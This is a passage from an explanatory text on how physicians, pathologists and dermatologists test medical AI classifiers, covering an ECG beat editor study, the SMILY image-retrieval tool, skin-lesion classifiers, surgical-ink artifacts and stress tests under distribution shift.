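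Amplifying the whole excerpt is also awkward because Kachuee and colleagues rescaled every recording to run from zero to one before extracting the beats. An amplified beat therefore either exceeds the range of the training data or, if the software rescales it again, returns to its original amplitude.

### Fewer agreements with wrong predictions

The researchers recruited the 14 participants through their own networks and met them by video call. The paper's abstract describes all 14 as physicians. Each participant opened the interface through a link, shared their screen and thought aloud. Sessions lasted 52 minutes on average.

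Each participant completed three conditions: the feature-importance baseline, the similar examples, and the similar examples with the editor. The researchers randomised the order of the first two but always put the editor last. They presented each interface as a separate model to discourage participants from carrying over their opinions. Each condition contained 12 beats, three from each class, and the model misclassified four. None of the misclassified beats were normal, since the model rarely gets those wrong.

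Unlike the cardiologist in the pacemaker pilot, the participants did not bring their own cases. They were told that the model performed well overall, then saw a set of cases in which a third of its predictions were wrong. The researchers recorded how often participants agreed with the model, and counted "not sure" the same as disagreement.

| Model's prediction | Feature importance | Similar examples | Similar examples and editor |
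|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (8 beats) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Wrong (4 beats) | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Participants using the baseline agreed with the model more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Seven initially leaned towards the correct answer but then found reasons to reject it. One physician thought a beat looked abnormal, saw that the model had labelled it normal, and then cited the small QRS complex and the normal slope of the T wave as reasons to agree. The highlights may have made this easier because they drew attention to segments without giving evidence against the label.

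Similar examples reduced participants' agreement with wrong predictions by 25 percentage points and left their agreement with correct ones about the same, which is the right pattern for appropriate reliance. But participants who no longer agreed with a wrong prediction had not necessarily found the correct class. Many wanted more information about the patient before deciding, which is sensible in a clinic but does not show that their diagnoses became more accurate.

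The editor produced no measured gain over the examples alone. Agreement with wrong predictions was 0.02 higher with it, at 0.50, and agreement with correct ones was slightly lower. The study was too small to rule out a real effect in either direction. Agreement with wrong predictions varied considerably among the 14 participants, with standard deviations of 0.27 without the editor and 0.24 with it. If the two conditions are treated as independent, the uncertainty around the 0.02 difference is roughly 0.2 either way. By the same rough calculation, the drop of 0.25 from the baseline is more than twice its standard error, although the paper reports no significance tests. Each condition also had only four wrong predictions, so a single deceptive beat could change an average considerably.

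The fixed order of the conditions makes the editor even harder to judge. By the third condition, participants had already seen 24 beats and practised with the similar examples, which should have helped them, but they may also have been tired. Neither effect can be separated from the editor's. Using the editor was also optional, and participants tended to skip it when the neighbours were consistent because they saw no need to check.

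### Who had something to test

Ten of the 11 physicians used the editor to test a specific hypothesis about the model, but none of the three students did. The students often told the researchers that they did not know enough, and that someone with more experience might know what to test. The editor depends on users who can predict what an edit should do, and the students had few predictions.

Six participants, including two of the students, made several small edits to see whether the label was stable. This check requires less knowledge, since the user only has to believe that a slight change should not matter. The results raised confidence in some cases and lowered it in others. One student saw a normal beat stay normal through a series of edits and felt good about the model. Another saw a beat switch quickly from supraventricular to normal and doubted whether the model could distinguish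 the two. That doubt was well founded, since the model was about 70% accurate on supraventricular beats.

Five participants made edits whose results they could not interpret. Typically, they expected an edit to push a beat towards an abnormal class, but the neighbours became more normal instead. Suresh and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of abnormal beats in the training data. The participants appropriately relied less on the model in these cases. None of them guessed the cause, but they readily understood it when the researchers explained it afterwards. A line on the page stating that fewer than 3% of the training beats were supraventricular might have helped them more than another editing tool.

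### A beat that was supposed to be narrow

One physician (P9) was unsure about the label of a beat with mostly ventricular neighbours. The beat looked almost normal but "a little narrow, which is partly what ventricular means". P9 reasoned that narrowness explained the model's answer, so stretching the beat would make the answer more normal. When P9 stretched it, the neighbours shifted towards normal, and P9 became more confident that the beat was ventricular.

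Another physician in the study, P13, used the opposite rule: "with ventricular ectopic, the QRS spike should be broad". Cardiology guidelines support P13. The Brazilian Society of Cardiology's *Diretriz da Sociedade Brasileira de Cardiologia sobre a Análise e Emissão* (2022) states that the QRS complex of an early ventricular beat usually lasts more than 120 milliseconds. A normal adult QRS complex lasts 80 to 100 milliseconds, according to *Remote, smart telemonitoring of COVID-19 survivors for early detection of deterioration*. A ventricular beat is broad because its signal spreads largely through heart muscle, which conducts more slowly than the heart's specialised wiring. The Brazilian guideline allows for exceptions when the beat starts in the wall between the ventricles or close to that wiring, so a ventricular beat can be narrow, but narrowness is not a sign that a beat is ventricular.

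The verdict on the model depends entirely on which rule the tester applies:

| Tester's rule | Expected effect of stretching | Observed effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular beats are narrow (P9) | More normal | More normal | Pass |
| Ventricular beats are broad (P13 and the guideline) | More ventricular | More normal | Fail |

P9 correctly learned that widening this beat moved the model's prediction towards normal, but mistakenly treated agreement with the model as evidence that both were right. P9 described the general habit: "If I can predict what's going to happen I'm more likely to be confident".

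A small calculation shows when the habit is safe. Suppose that the model has learned either the correct relation between width and class or its reverse, and that the expert likewise believes either the correct rule or its reverse. Let *r* be the probability that the model is right, before the test, and *q* the probability that the expert is right. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability that the model is right once they have agreed is

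*qr* / [*qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)]

If a model has *r* = 0.7, agreement with an expert who is right 90% of the time raises the probability to 95%. Agreement with an expert who is right half the time leaves it at 70%, so the test adds no information. If the expert is right only 30% of the time, agreement lowers the probability to 50%, so confidence should fall. P9's confidence rose because P9 was sure of the rule, and nothing on the screen could give P9 reason to doubt it.

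The result has other possible explanations besides the model having learned the rule backwards. The "normal" class in this dataset includes beats with bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction that widens the QRS complex, so some broad beats do belong there. If P9 stretched the whole excerpt, the timing also changed. The other participants' failed predictions suggest a third explanation. Nearly nine in ten training beats are normal, so almost any edit that makes a beat unusual may make the model more likely to call it normal. In that case, "it will become more normal" is the easiest prediction to get right, and a correct one provides little evidence.

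P9 could have separated these explanations with two more edits. One is to compress only the QRS complex of a clearly broad ventricular beat, which should make the beat less ventricular according to the guideline but more ventricular according to P9's rule. The other is to stretch the QRS complex of a clearly normal beat. If both edits increase the number of normal neighbours, the likely cause is that normal beats are the largest class.

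Suresh and colleagues did not comment on the conflict between P9 and P13, and their illustration of the editor has a related weakness. They suggest that a user might see a narrow beat labelled supraventricular, assume the label is due to its narrowness, and stretch the beat to make it more normal. But normal beats are narrow too, so widening one is an odd way to make it normal. *III SBC Guidelines on the Analysis and Issuance of Electrocardiographic Reports* also describes supraventricular beats that are wide because they take an abnormal route through the ventricles. The participants also lacked the grid that physicians normally use to measure an ECG. At 125 samples a second, the gap between a normal QRS complex of 100 milliseconds and the 120-millisecond threshold is two or three samples, which few people could judge by eye.

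A second reader would be an easy safeguard to add. If P9 had written down the rule before making the edit, P13 could have disputed it in a sentence.

### What-if tools for patient records

A patient record is easier to edit than a heartbeat, since a clinician can type in a new laboratory value. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) lists "what-if analysis" among the common designs for medical software. In one system it describes, users pick a laboratory test, set its value and watch the predicted risk change. The review warns that measurements are correlated. Heart rate often rises along with blood pressure, so changing only the blood pressure in a record may produce a combination that is rare in real patients.

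Clinicians may also use these tools to try to predict how a patient will respond to treatment, which the model cannot do. One health professional in the review wanted to adjust a patient's medicines and doses to see how their blood pressure would respond. *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out that edited inputs test the model's decision boundary and do not predict the effect of treatment. For example, if doctors give a strong drug mainly to very sick patients, a model may associate the drug with death. Deleting the drug from the record would then lower the predicted risk, but withdrawing it from the patient could be fatal.

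Some users of these tools also reason as P9 did. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, researchers showed cardiovascular professionals small tables of altered patient values and the resulting predicted risks. Many found that the tables matched their clinical experience. One clinician was satisfied to see that lowering NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, lowered the predicted risk of worsening heart failure, because this fitted daily practice. The clinician started from a much sounder premise than P9 but made the same kind of inference. Several participants also misread the table's three rows as measurements of one patient over time, mistaking hypothetical edits for a medical history.

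Suresh and colleagues suggested that software could propose edits for users who do not know what to test. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) tried something similar, generating altered ECGs that change a classifier's answer and showing them to three practitioners. They did not want to view every possible change of class and preferred focused alternatives that they could steer themselves. According to the paper, a proposed edit must change the prediction, which software can confirm, and produce a waveform that makes physiological sense, which a clinician must judge. SepsisLab, a tool described in *Rethinking human-AI collaboration in complex medical decision making*, takes a more practical approach to sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, by suggesting which additional laboratory tests would most affect the model's uncertainty. The clinician can then obtain a real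 value instead of inventing one.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports a gap similar to the one between students and physicians in the heartbeat study. Sixteen clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics explored risk predictions based on patients' records over time. Junior clinicians used the system to structure their own analysis, while experts tried to challenge its logic.

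A more recent study suggests that interaction can harm people with less experience. In *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making*, Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero (2026) tested two interfaces to a model that predicts sepsis. Seventeen clinicians took part between April and June 2025. One interface gave a fixed summary of the most important features with an explanation in clinical language. The other let users question the model in several ways. Each clinician judged three patients with each interface, and one of the three predictions was deliberately wrong.

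After seeing the prediction, participants were 72.5% accurate with the fixed summary and 74.5% accurate with the interactive version, a difference of one decision out of 51. The interactive version took longer, required more mental effort and scored lower for usability (71.3 against 85.9 out of 100). Average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.67 after participants saw its predictions, without a matching gain in accuracy.

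The overall accuracy did not show that participants moved towards the model's answer whether or not it was right. The largest fall in accuracy, 40 percentage points, came when the interactive version wrongly predicted sepsis. Clinicians with intensive-care experience resisted the wrong prediction 86% of the time with either interface. Among less experienced clinicians, 50% resisted it with the fixed summary and only 20% with the interactive version. These percentages are consistent with a group of seven experienced and ten less experienced clinicians, so the drop from 50% to 20% would be a difference of three people. Fredriksdotter and colleagues did not test this drop for statistical significance. They recommend a simple display by default, with the interactive features available to those who want them.

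## Pathologists use search controls to test an image-retrieval system

The heartbeat editor displayed similar past beats to help physicians judge a label. An image-retrieval system shows similar past cases but doesn't label the new one. A pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue samples, submits a picture of a new biopsy. The system returns pictures of earlier patients' tissue with their diagnoses, and the pathologist compares them with the new picture before making a diagnosis.

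Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) built an image-retrieval system at Google called SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours), which they describe in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*. They gave it controls for steering the search, and the pathologists who tried it also used those controls to test the algorithm.

The results of an image search are rarely simply wrong, because two tissue images can be alike in stain, gland shape or cancer severity, and a pathologist may care about only one of these. In prostate cancer, for example, the difference between grade 3 and the more serious grade 4 depends largely on how far the glands have fused. When a pathologist is grading an image with fused glands, an image with the same stain but separate glands is a poor match.

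### How the three controls work

SMILY finds similar images much as the heartbeat display found similar beats, but its neural network represents each image with 128 numbers instead of 32. A page shows about 15 results. *Similar image search for histopathology* (Hegde, Hipp and colleagues, 2019) reports that the developers trained the network on pictures of people, animals and objects, not pathology images. The network therefore had no training in which tissue features matter to a diagnosis.

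With refine-by-region, the pathologist crops part of the image, such as a single gland, and the crop becomes the new query. If the crop is too long and thin for the network, a red outline marks the area that the software will use.

With refine-by-example, the pathologist picks results that look right. If *e*₁ to *e*ₖ are the lists of numbers for the *k* chosen images, the new query is their average:

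*q*′ = (*e*₁ + … + *e*ₖ) / *k*

The patient's own image drops out of the search at this point.

With refine-by-concept, the pathologist moves a slider labelled with a medical feature, such as "fused glands". To build the sliders, two pathologists marked which features appeared in 100 images. For each feature, a simple classifier then found the boundary between images with it and images without it. The direction at right angles to that boundary, *V*, points towards more of the feature. Moving the slider by an amount *s* changes the query from *q* to

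*q*′ = *q* + *sV*

and the software searches again from there. About 20 labelled images were enough to find nearly the same direction as the full set.

Cai and colleagues first checked that the controls worked. Pathologists rated from 1 to 7 how strongly the desired feature appeared in the results, without knowing which results came from a refined search.

| Control | Rating before refinement | Rating after refinement | Comparisons in which the feature increased |
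|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 2.8 | 5.3 | 88% |
| Example | 2.8 | 4.6 | 82% |
| Concept | 2.6 | 5.4 | 99% |

A slider can still change more than its label suggests. Another pathologist, who saw the results without the sliders' names, identified most of the features but also named three other features for the fused-glands slider. At its highest setting, that slider sometimes returned images of harmless supporting tissue, whose small dots resemble heavily fused glands.

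### The comparison with a plain results page

Twelve pathologists, who averaged about ten years' experience after residency, compared SMILY with a conventional page that listed the most similar images in order. Each completed a 30-minute tutorial and then examined six prostate images, three with each, in random order. Cai and colleagues chose images on which pathologists had previously disagreed. Two lay on the border between grades, two contained an irrelevant feature larger than the relevant one, and two contained mixed patterns.

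Participants rated usefulness and effort after each image, and the remaining items once at the end. All ratings were out of 7.

| Measure | SMILY | Conventional page | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images found | 4.7 | 3.7 | 0.025 |
| Effort | 2.8 | 3.3 | 0.034 |
| Trust: capability | 6.0 | 4.7 | 0.01 |
| Trust: benevolence | 5.8 | 2.6 | <0.001 |
| Help in thinking through the diagnosis | 5.0 | 3.4 | 0.003 |
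| Would continue using it | 5.6 | 2.7 | 0.001 |

All twelve pathologists preferred SMILY, seven of them "totally". But Cai and colleagues found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy (*p* = 0.55) or confidence (*p* = 0.7), and they don't report the accuracy figures. With 36 diagnoses per version, the study could have detected only a very large difference. If pathologists were right about 70% of the time with both versions, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 21 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that finding subtle differences would take a full clinical trial.

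### Turning the controls into tests

When pathologists got unexpected results, they formed theories about the cause. One suspected that a second gland in the query image was responsible and wanted to cut it out and search again. This is an expected-change check, because the odd results should disappear if the theory is right.

Others wondered whether the mistake was their own. One kept getting images of prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia (PIN), an abnormal growth of cells that can precede cancer, and said, "Now I'm questioning myself". Pathologists checked by cropping out whatever they thought was misleading the search and running it again.

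Suppose a pathologist thinks the search returned PIN images because of a fold in the tissue, so she crops the fold out. If PIN images keep appearing, the fold was not the only cause, and she should check the remaining tissue for PIN. If they disappear, something in the cropped area caused them, but she still doesn't know whether she or the algorithm was wrong, because cropping out real PIN would have the same effect. She has to look at that area again, and could submit it as a separate query to see which images the algorithm returns.

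Before searching, some participants began cropping out areas they expected to cause trouble. This saves time, but they no longer find out whether those areas matter.

Some pathologists used the sliders for a different kind of test, moving the fused-glands slider back and forth to see how earlier patients' diagnoses changed as the glands became more fused, then judging where the new case belonged. A slider adjustment took a median of 15 seconds, compared with 86 seconds for a round of choosing examples, so a pathologist could try five or six slider settings in the time one round took. Anyone who can upload an image can crop it first, but only the developer can add a slider.

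Pathologists also used the controls to check their diagnoses, and felt reassured when more of the results came from the category they suspected. This reasoning is close to circular with refine-by-example, because a pathologist who suspects grade 3 and picks two grade 3 images will get more images like those two. The patient's tissue is no longer part of the query, so the pathologist could get the same results if the patient had grade 4. One participant had a similar worry about the sliders and asked whether the user might be "injecting too much of my interpretation".

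Cai and colleagues recognise this risk of confirmation bias. They suggest that the software could show refinements the user has not tried, or alert the user when a refinement adds evidence for a different diagnosis.

### Whether the higher trust was deserved

Whether SMILY deserved the pathologists' trust depends on what they were trusting it to do. It deserved a higher capability rating as a search tool, since the blind ratings confirmed that the controls brought up more of what users asked for. The unrefined search also needed correcting. Hegde and colleagues had pathologists score prostate results from 0 to 100 without knowing whether SMILY or chance had selected them. SMILY's results averaged 61, compared with 30 for random selection. To score 75 or more, a result needed the right cancer grade, or normal tissue had to match normal tissue. For the average to be 61, at least 18% of SMILY's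 results must have failed that standard.

The largest gap was in the benevolence rating, which measures whether the system seems to serve the user's interests. Software that responds to requests will naturally score higher on this than a fixed list, whether or not its results are medically sound.

To rely on SMILY appropriately, pathologists would need to reject misleading images, but the study did not measure how often they did. It therefore provides no evidence that they should have trusted SMILY more as a guide to diagnosis. In a more useful comparison, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians using a different tool were 62.5% accurate when its suggestion was correct and 40.0% accurate when it was wrong.

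The study also cannot show that testing the algorithm caused the rise in trust. Participants may just have liked getting better results with less effort. SMILY also had filters, groupings and a chart that the conventional page lacked, and participants could probably tell which version was new despite the neutral names "Version A" and "Version B".

### What pathologists want to know before they start

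In a companion study, *Hello AI* (2019), Cai and a partly different team interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the AI assistant's general strengths and weaknesses, its medical point of view and what its developers had designed it to do. They compared this with what they learn about colleagues they ask for second opinions, such as how strict their standards are.

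Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) list these questions in more detail in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*. Trial cases are much more useful for answering some of them than others.

| What pathologists wanted to know | What trial cases can show |
|---|---|
| How accurate is it overall? | Little, since a few dozen cases cannot establish a low error rate |
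| How does it handle difficult tissue, such as crushed samples? | A good deal, if the pathologist has such samples with confirmed diagnoses |
| Does it use the patient's history? | Whether the output changes when only the history changes |
| Does it tend to grade too severely or too leniently? | A tendency, from borderline cases that specialists have graded |
| Whose diagnoses did the developers train it on? | Nothing |
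| Did they design it to avoid missed cancers or false alarms? | A hint, from which error is more common |

The developers could not answer all of the pathologists' questions either. They had labelled their images by cancer grade but not by problems such as crushed tissue, so they could not calculate the model's accuracy on those cases until they added new labels.

Cai, Winter and colleagues put the answers into a slide deck for 20 pathologists, who then graded biopsies with and without the assistant. The deck's most popular advice concerned cases where a pathologist hesitates between grade group 1, the mildest, and grade group 2. If the assistant grades such a case as group 1, the pathologist should consider that answer carefully, because pathologists tend to grade these cases too severely. The developers found this tendency by comparing the model with general pathologists. A pathologist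 could not easily have discovered it from trial cases alone, because they don't reveal one's own errors unless someone supplies the correct grades.

Of the 17 pathologists who gave feedback, nine mentioned this advice afterwards. Their accuracy rose from 71% without the assistant to 78% with it, while the other eight improved from 69% to 72%. This comparison does not prove that the advice helped, because the researchers made it after the fact and the nine may just have been more attentive. One participant found the slides hard to absorb without seeing the tool in use, which is a good reason to combine written information with trial cases.

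### Trial cases as an introduction to a tool

Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and four students for *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*. The participants wanted to try the AI system themselves as well as see benchmark results.

Pathologists in the United States now have a place to do this. In *Immersive AI Platform for Pathologists Set to Launch at CAP25 in Orlando* (2025), the College of American Pathologists announced the AI Playground, a simulated workplace where its members can use AI tools without affecting patients. Most pathologists had previously seen such tools only in talks and vendors' demonstrations, according to an abstract in the Digital Pathology Association's *PV25 Schedule of Events*. The platform supplies test images with expert annotations, so users can compare a tool's output with a reference answer. The college's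 magazine, CAP Today, reports that members can also try the tools before any contact with the vendors.

However, ready-made images can miss problems that occur on a hospital's own slides. One specialist told CAP Today that he had expected the slide scanner to matter little for an algorithm that reads frozen sections (samples frozen for quick examination), but the algorithm's performance "took a big hit" on a different scanner. Another interviewee advised colleagues to "try to break the model any way you can". A hospital would need to include slides from its own scanner to find scanner-related faults.

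Some evidence suggests that well-chosen cases can teach people when to reject a model's advice. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), people answered selected examples and then learned whether they and the AI had been right. About half worked out where the AI made errors, and their performance improved. Results were mixed in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), where training raised accuracy by 5.4% on a task with driving images but had no effect on multiple-choice questions.

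Recent clinical work still finds that clinicians can become more confident without becoming more accurate. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* describes trust as something clinicians build by checking a model's logic against medical knowledge. In its study, 16 clinicians rated their trust in the system at 5.18 out of 7 on average. Their confidence rose significantly when they used it (*p* = 0.018), but their diagnostic accuracy did not improve significantly.

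*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes a way of introducing clinicians to a system that would measure both. Clinicians would first work through a set of uncertain cases alone, revising their judgement and confidence as new information arrived, and then work through a comparable set with the system. The first set would provide a record of each clinician's unaided performance, which the pathologists with the slide deck did not have when deciding whether to follow the assistant. The framework is a proposal, so it does not show that clinicians introduced to a tool this way make better decisions.

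## Dermatologists test skin-lesion classifiers with their own and altered photographs

A skin classifier is one of the easier medical models for an outsider to test, because its input is an ordinary photograph. In 2018, the Korean dermatologist Seung Seog Han and colleagues put one on a public web page, where anyone could upload a picture of a lesion and get a short list of possible diagnoses. Dermatologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York soon tested it with uploaded pictures and got poor results.

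### A hundred cancers from another collection

The classifier distinguished among 12 skin conditions, including melanoma, other skin cancers, and harmless moles and warts. Its developers had adapted an existing image-recognition network by training it on 19,398 photographs, many from Asan Medical Center in Seoul.

Navarrete-Dechent, Dusza and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Dermatological Diagnosis*, tested it on 100 photographs of biopsied skin cancers from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration's public archive. Its first answer was correct for 29 of them, and its list of up to five suggestions included the correct diagnosis for 58.

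The New York dermatologists also ran invariance checks. They submitted three pairs of images, each a photograph and an edited copy. They changed the zoom in one copy, changed the contrast and brightness in another, and flipped the third. The classifier's output changed each time.

The flip is a fairer test here than it was for the pacemaker detector, since a mole has no left or right side. Changing the zoom is more debatable, because melanomas tend to be larger than moles and a classifier might reasonably treat a lesion that fills the frame as more suspicious. But a photograph without a ruler does not show a lesion's true size, and the user decides how close to hold the camera, so a classifier that relies on apparent size will make mistakes in practice.

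Another public skin application did about as badly. *Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Online Artificial Intelligence Application* (2020) reports a test with 521 images of 26 conditions. The application's first answer was correct for 22.8% of the images, and its top five answers included the correct one for 56.4%.

### How to read the classifier's scores

Han, Lim and colleagues (2018) replied in the same journal with *Interpretation of the Outputs of a Deep Learning Model*. The 29% figure depends heavily on how one interprets the outputs.

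A classifier of this kind usually calculates a raw score *z*ᵢ for each condition *i* and converts the scores to shares that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The melanoma score therefore depends on how well the other 11 conditions fit. Suppose a melanoma receives 0.50 for "mole", 0.35 for "melanoma" and 0.15 for everything else. The top-ranked answer is wrong, but a dermatologist who saw the 0.35 would be very unlikely to send the patient home. Developers can allow for this by flagging any lesion whose melanoma score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.2, even if another condition ranks first.

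A wrong diagnosis may also lead to the right decision. A patient whose squamous cell carcinoma is labeled "basal cell carcinoma" still needs a biopsy. *Planet-wide performance of a skin disease AI algorithm validated in Korea* (Han, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested a later version of the classifier on hospital photographs. The classifier's first answer was correct for 33.3% of squamous cell carcinomas, but it named some form of cancer for 50.2%.

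Physicians also find it difficult to diagnose skin tumours from photographs. Han and colleagues cite a comparison covering 43 types of skin tumour, in which attending physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 68.1% of cases. Physicians who saw only photographs of the same cases were correct in 37.7%. The 29% figure looks less bad beside 37.7%, although the two figures come from different sets of cases.

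The New York test showed that people who followed the classifier's first answer would often be misled, at least on photographs like these. But all 100 photographs were of cancers, so the test could not measure false alarms or show whether the classifier can separate cancers from harmless lesions. A threshold low enough to flag all 100 might also flag nearly every mole.

A classifier should give the same lesion similar scores before and after its photograph is edited, however users interpret those scores. A small change matters less if the score stays on the same side of the threshold, but users who see the list of diagnoses change have good reason to doubt it.

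Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) discussed both letters in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* and argued that the clinical value of such tools depends partly on whether they generalise across diagnostic settings. The developers and their critics later tested this together.

### Distribution shift in skin photographs

Distribution shift means that the cases a model receives in use differ systematically from those in its training data. If *x* is a photograph and *y* is the diagnosis, the combinations of *x* and *y* occur with different frequencies in the two settings:

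*P*_training(*x*, *y*) ≠ *P*_use(*x*, *y*)

Patients and photographs may differ between the settings where a skin classifier is used. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, for example, so the same disease can look different in Seoul, Edinburgh and Lagos. A hospital photographer uses good lighting, while a patient at home may hold a phone too close. Doctors at a cancer clinic also see many more cancers than doctors at a general practice, and a different mix of harmless conditions.

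Distribution shift does not always lower a model's score. In the developers' original tests, the AUC for melanoma fell from 0.96 on photographs from Asan to 0.88 on a collection from Edinburgh, but the AUC for squamous cell carcinoma rose from 0.83 to 0.91. So the large number of Korean patients in the training data does not by itself explain the low score in New York. To find the cause, an expert has to vary one thing at a time, for instance by photographing the same lesion with a clinic camera and with a phone.

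### Critics and developers test internet photographs together

Three of the six New York authors joined the developers to write *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier* (Han, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues, 2022). By then the classifier, called Model Dermatology, covered 184 conditions. The developers had concentrated on improving the training data rather than the network's design, adding pictures of common disorders from the internet and many crops of both lesions and normal skin. The paper lists the 2018 letter among the academic discussions that shaped the model.

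The researchers collected 1,282 images that people posted to a melanoma forum on Reddit between January 2020 and July 2021. Four dermatologists and a plastic surgeon voted on the diagnoses. The researchers compared the results with two hospital collections and a set of photographs that patients in Chile had sent to dermatologists.

The rest of this section often uses two measures from the table below. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the model flags, and specificity is the share of other lesions that it leaves unflagged.

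| Source of photographs | First answer correct | AUC for cancer | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean hospitals | 54.5% | 0.969 | 90.1% | 91.7% |
| Edinburgh collection | 64.0% | 0.925 | 97.7% | 52.0% |
| Reddit | 39.2% | 0.800 | 67.5% | 77.0% |
| Patients in Chile | 46.5% | Not calculated (four cancers) | Not calculated | Not calculated |

Every row used the same threshold, which the developers had set so that the model caught 90% of cancers in the Korean photographs. On the Edinburgh collection, this threshold produced false alarms for nearly half of the benign lesions. On Reddit, the model missed about 40 of the 123 lesions that the panel considered malignant. A threshold that works well in one hospital can work badly elsewhere, which weakens the case for judging the classifier by a threshold.

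A model's alarms are correct less often when cancer is rarer, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. About 9% of the Korean hospital photographs showed cancer, and roughly half of the model's alarms on them were correct. If only 1% of patients had cancer, about one alarm in ten would be correct.

Poor photographs accounted for some of the errors on Reddit. The classifier's first answer was correct for 43.2% of images of adequate quality and 32.9% of the others. Six early-career physicians, including a first-year dermatology resident, scored 35.8% and 38.4%, so they did no worse on the poor images. But a component of the classifier had sorted the images by quality, so the "inadequate" group may contain images that are harder for the software than for people. The panel also excluded 24 images it could not diagnose, mostly because they were blurred, and users of a public web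 page will submit images like those.

Overall, the model's first answer was about as accurate as the physicians' (39.2% against 36.8%) and more accurate than the answers of laypeople who could search the internet (19.2%). Han and colleagues proposed using the model as an assistant rather than as a standalone diagnostic tool.

In the Chilean set, 10.3% of the images showed conditions that the model had not been trained on. Like the digit recogniser that labelled a dot a seven, the model could only choose among its trained categories. This is more dangerous when those categories include cancer. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models* tested algorithms from a public competition and found that the best 25 labelled 47.1% of images from untrained categories as malignant. A dermatologist can look for this fault by uploading photographs of a few harmless conditions missing from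 the model's categories.

### What surgical ink did to a melanoma classifier

Dermatologists at Heidelberg University suspected from their own routine that surgical ink in photographs could affect a melanoma classifier. Clinicians often mark a suspicious lesion with a violet surgical pen before removing it, and the ink can end up in the photograph. From August to November 2018, the team tested this on a classifier that regulators had approved for the European market. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which are photographs taken through a magnifying instrument called a dermatoscope.

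The team used 130 lesions: 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles. They gave the classifier three images of each lesion, one without ink, one with ink beside the lesion, and one cropped to exclude the ink.

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 moles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 58 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 |

The classifier mistook more than half of the moles for melanomas when there was ink in the picture. It also caught the one melanoma it had missed without ink. A dermatologist who tested only melanomas would therefore have concluded that ink was harmless or slightly helpful.

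False alarms fell from 58 to 3 after the team cropped out the margin, where the ink was, so the cause was probably in that margin. Marked photographs can also differ from unmarked ones in other ways, such as focus, lighting or how firmly someone pressed the dermatoscope against the skin. But if one of these had caused the false alarms by changing how the lesion looked, the alarms should have continued after cropping, since the lesion was still in the picture.

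However, the cropped images also produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, so cropping must have done more than remove ink. It also removes hair and surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the frame. Cropping the unmarked photographs in the same way would measure this separate effect. Testers could also cover the border without enlarging the lesion. *The Effects of Masking in Melanoma Image Classification with CNNs* describes several such edits, including a mask that hides 30% of the image around its edge and another that leaves only the lesion and a little skin visible.

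The training data probably explains this. If clinicians mark suspicious lesions more often than ordinary moles, ink will appear more often in photographs of melanoma, and the classifier can learn to treat it as a sign of melanoma. Measuring its accuracy on held-back photographs from the same clinics would not reveal the problem, because ink would be more common in the melanoma photographs there too.

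The Heidelberg result is much stronger evidence than a few edited pairs because the team applied the same edit to every lesion and counted the errors. The evidence on sensitivity is weaker because there were only 23 melanomas. Even with no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as 12% at 95% confidence. The team also tested only one version of one product. A clinic can avoid the problem fairly easily by photographing lesions before marking them, but this does not help with photographs already in its files.

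### From a suspicion to a stress test

In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) cited the ink result and the New York edits as reasons for a more systematic test. They trained their own neural networks to tell melanomas from moles, and the networks matched or exceeded dermatologists on conventional measures. The researchers then rotated the test photographs, flipped them horizontally and changed their brightness and contrast.

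They counted a lesion as a failure if at least one edit *T* moved the model's predicted probability of melanoma from *f*(*x*) to a value *f*(*T*(*x*)) on the other side of the decision threshold *t*. The threshold for one set of photographs was 20.9%, because the model's sensitivity at that value matched that of dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy.

Across the test sets, these simple edits led to false positives or false negatives for 6.5% to 22% of lesions. In the set from a Veterans Affairs teledermatology service, where doctors assess patients from photographs, the edits led to such errors for 16 of 101 lesions (15.8%). With a sample this size, the true rate could be from about 10% to 24%.

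Most changes in the model's output were small, with a median of 0.014. A change of that size usually doesn't change the label, but it can raise a lesion's score from 0.200 to 0.214 and switch the label from "mole" to "melanoma". Many failures may therefore involve lesions that were already close to the threshold. A page that displayed only the label would hide how little the score had changed and make the model look more erratic than it is.

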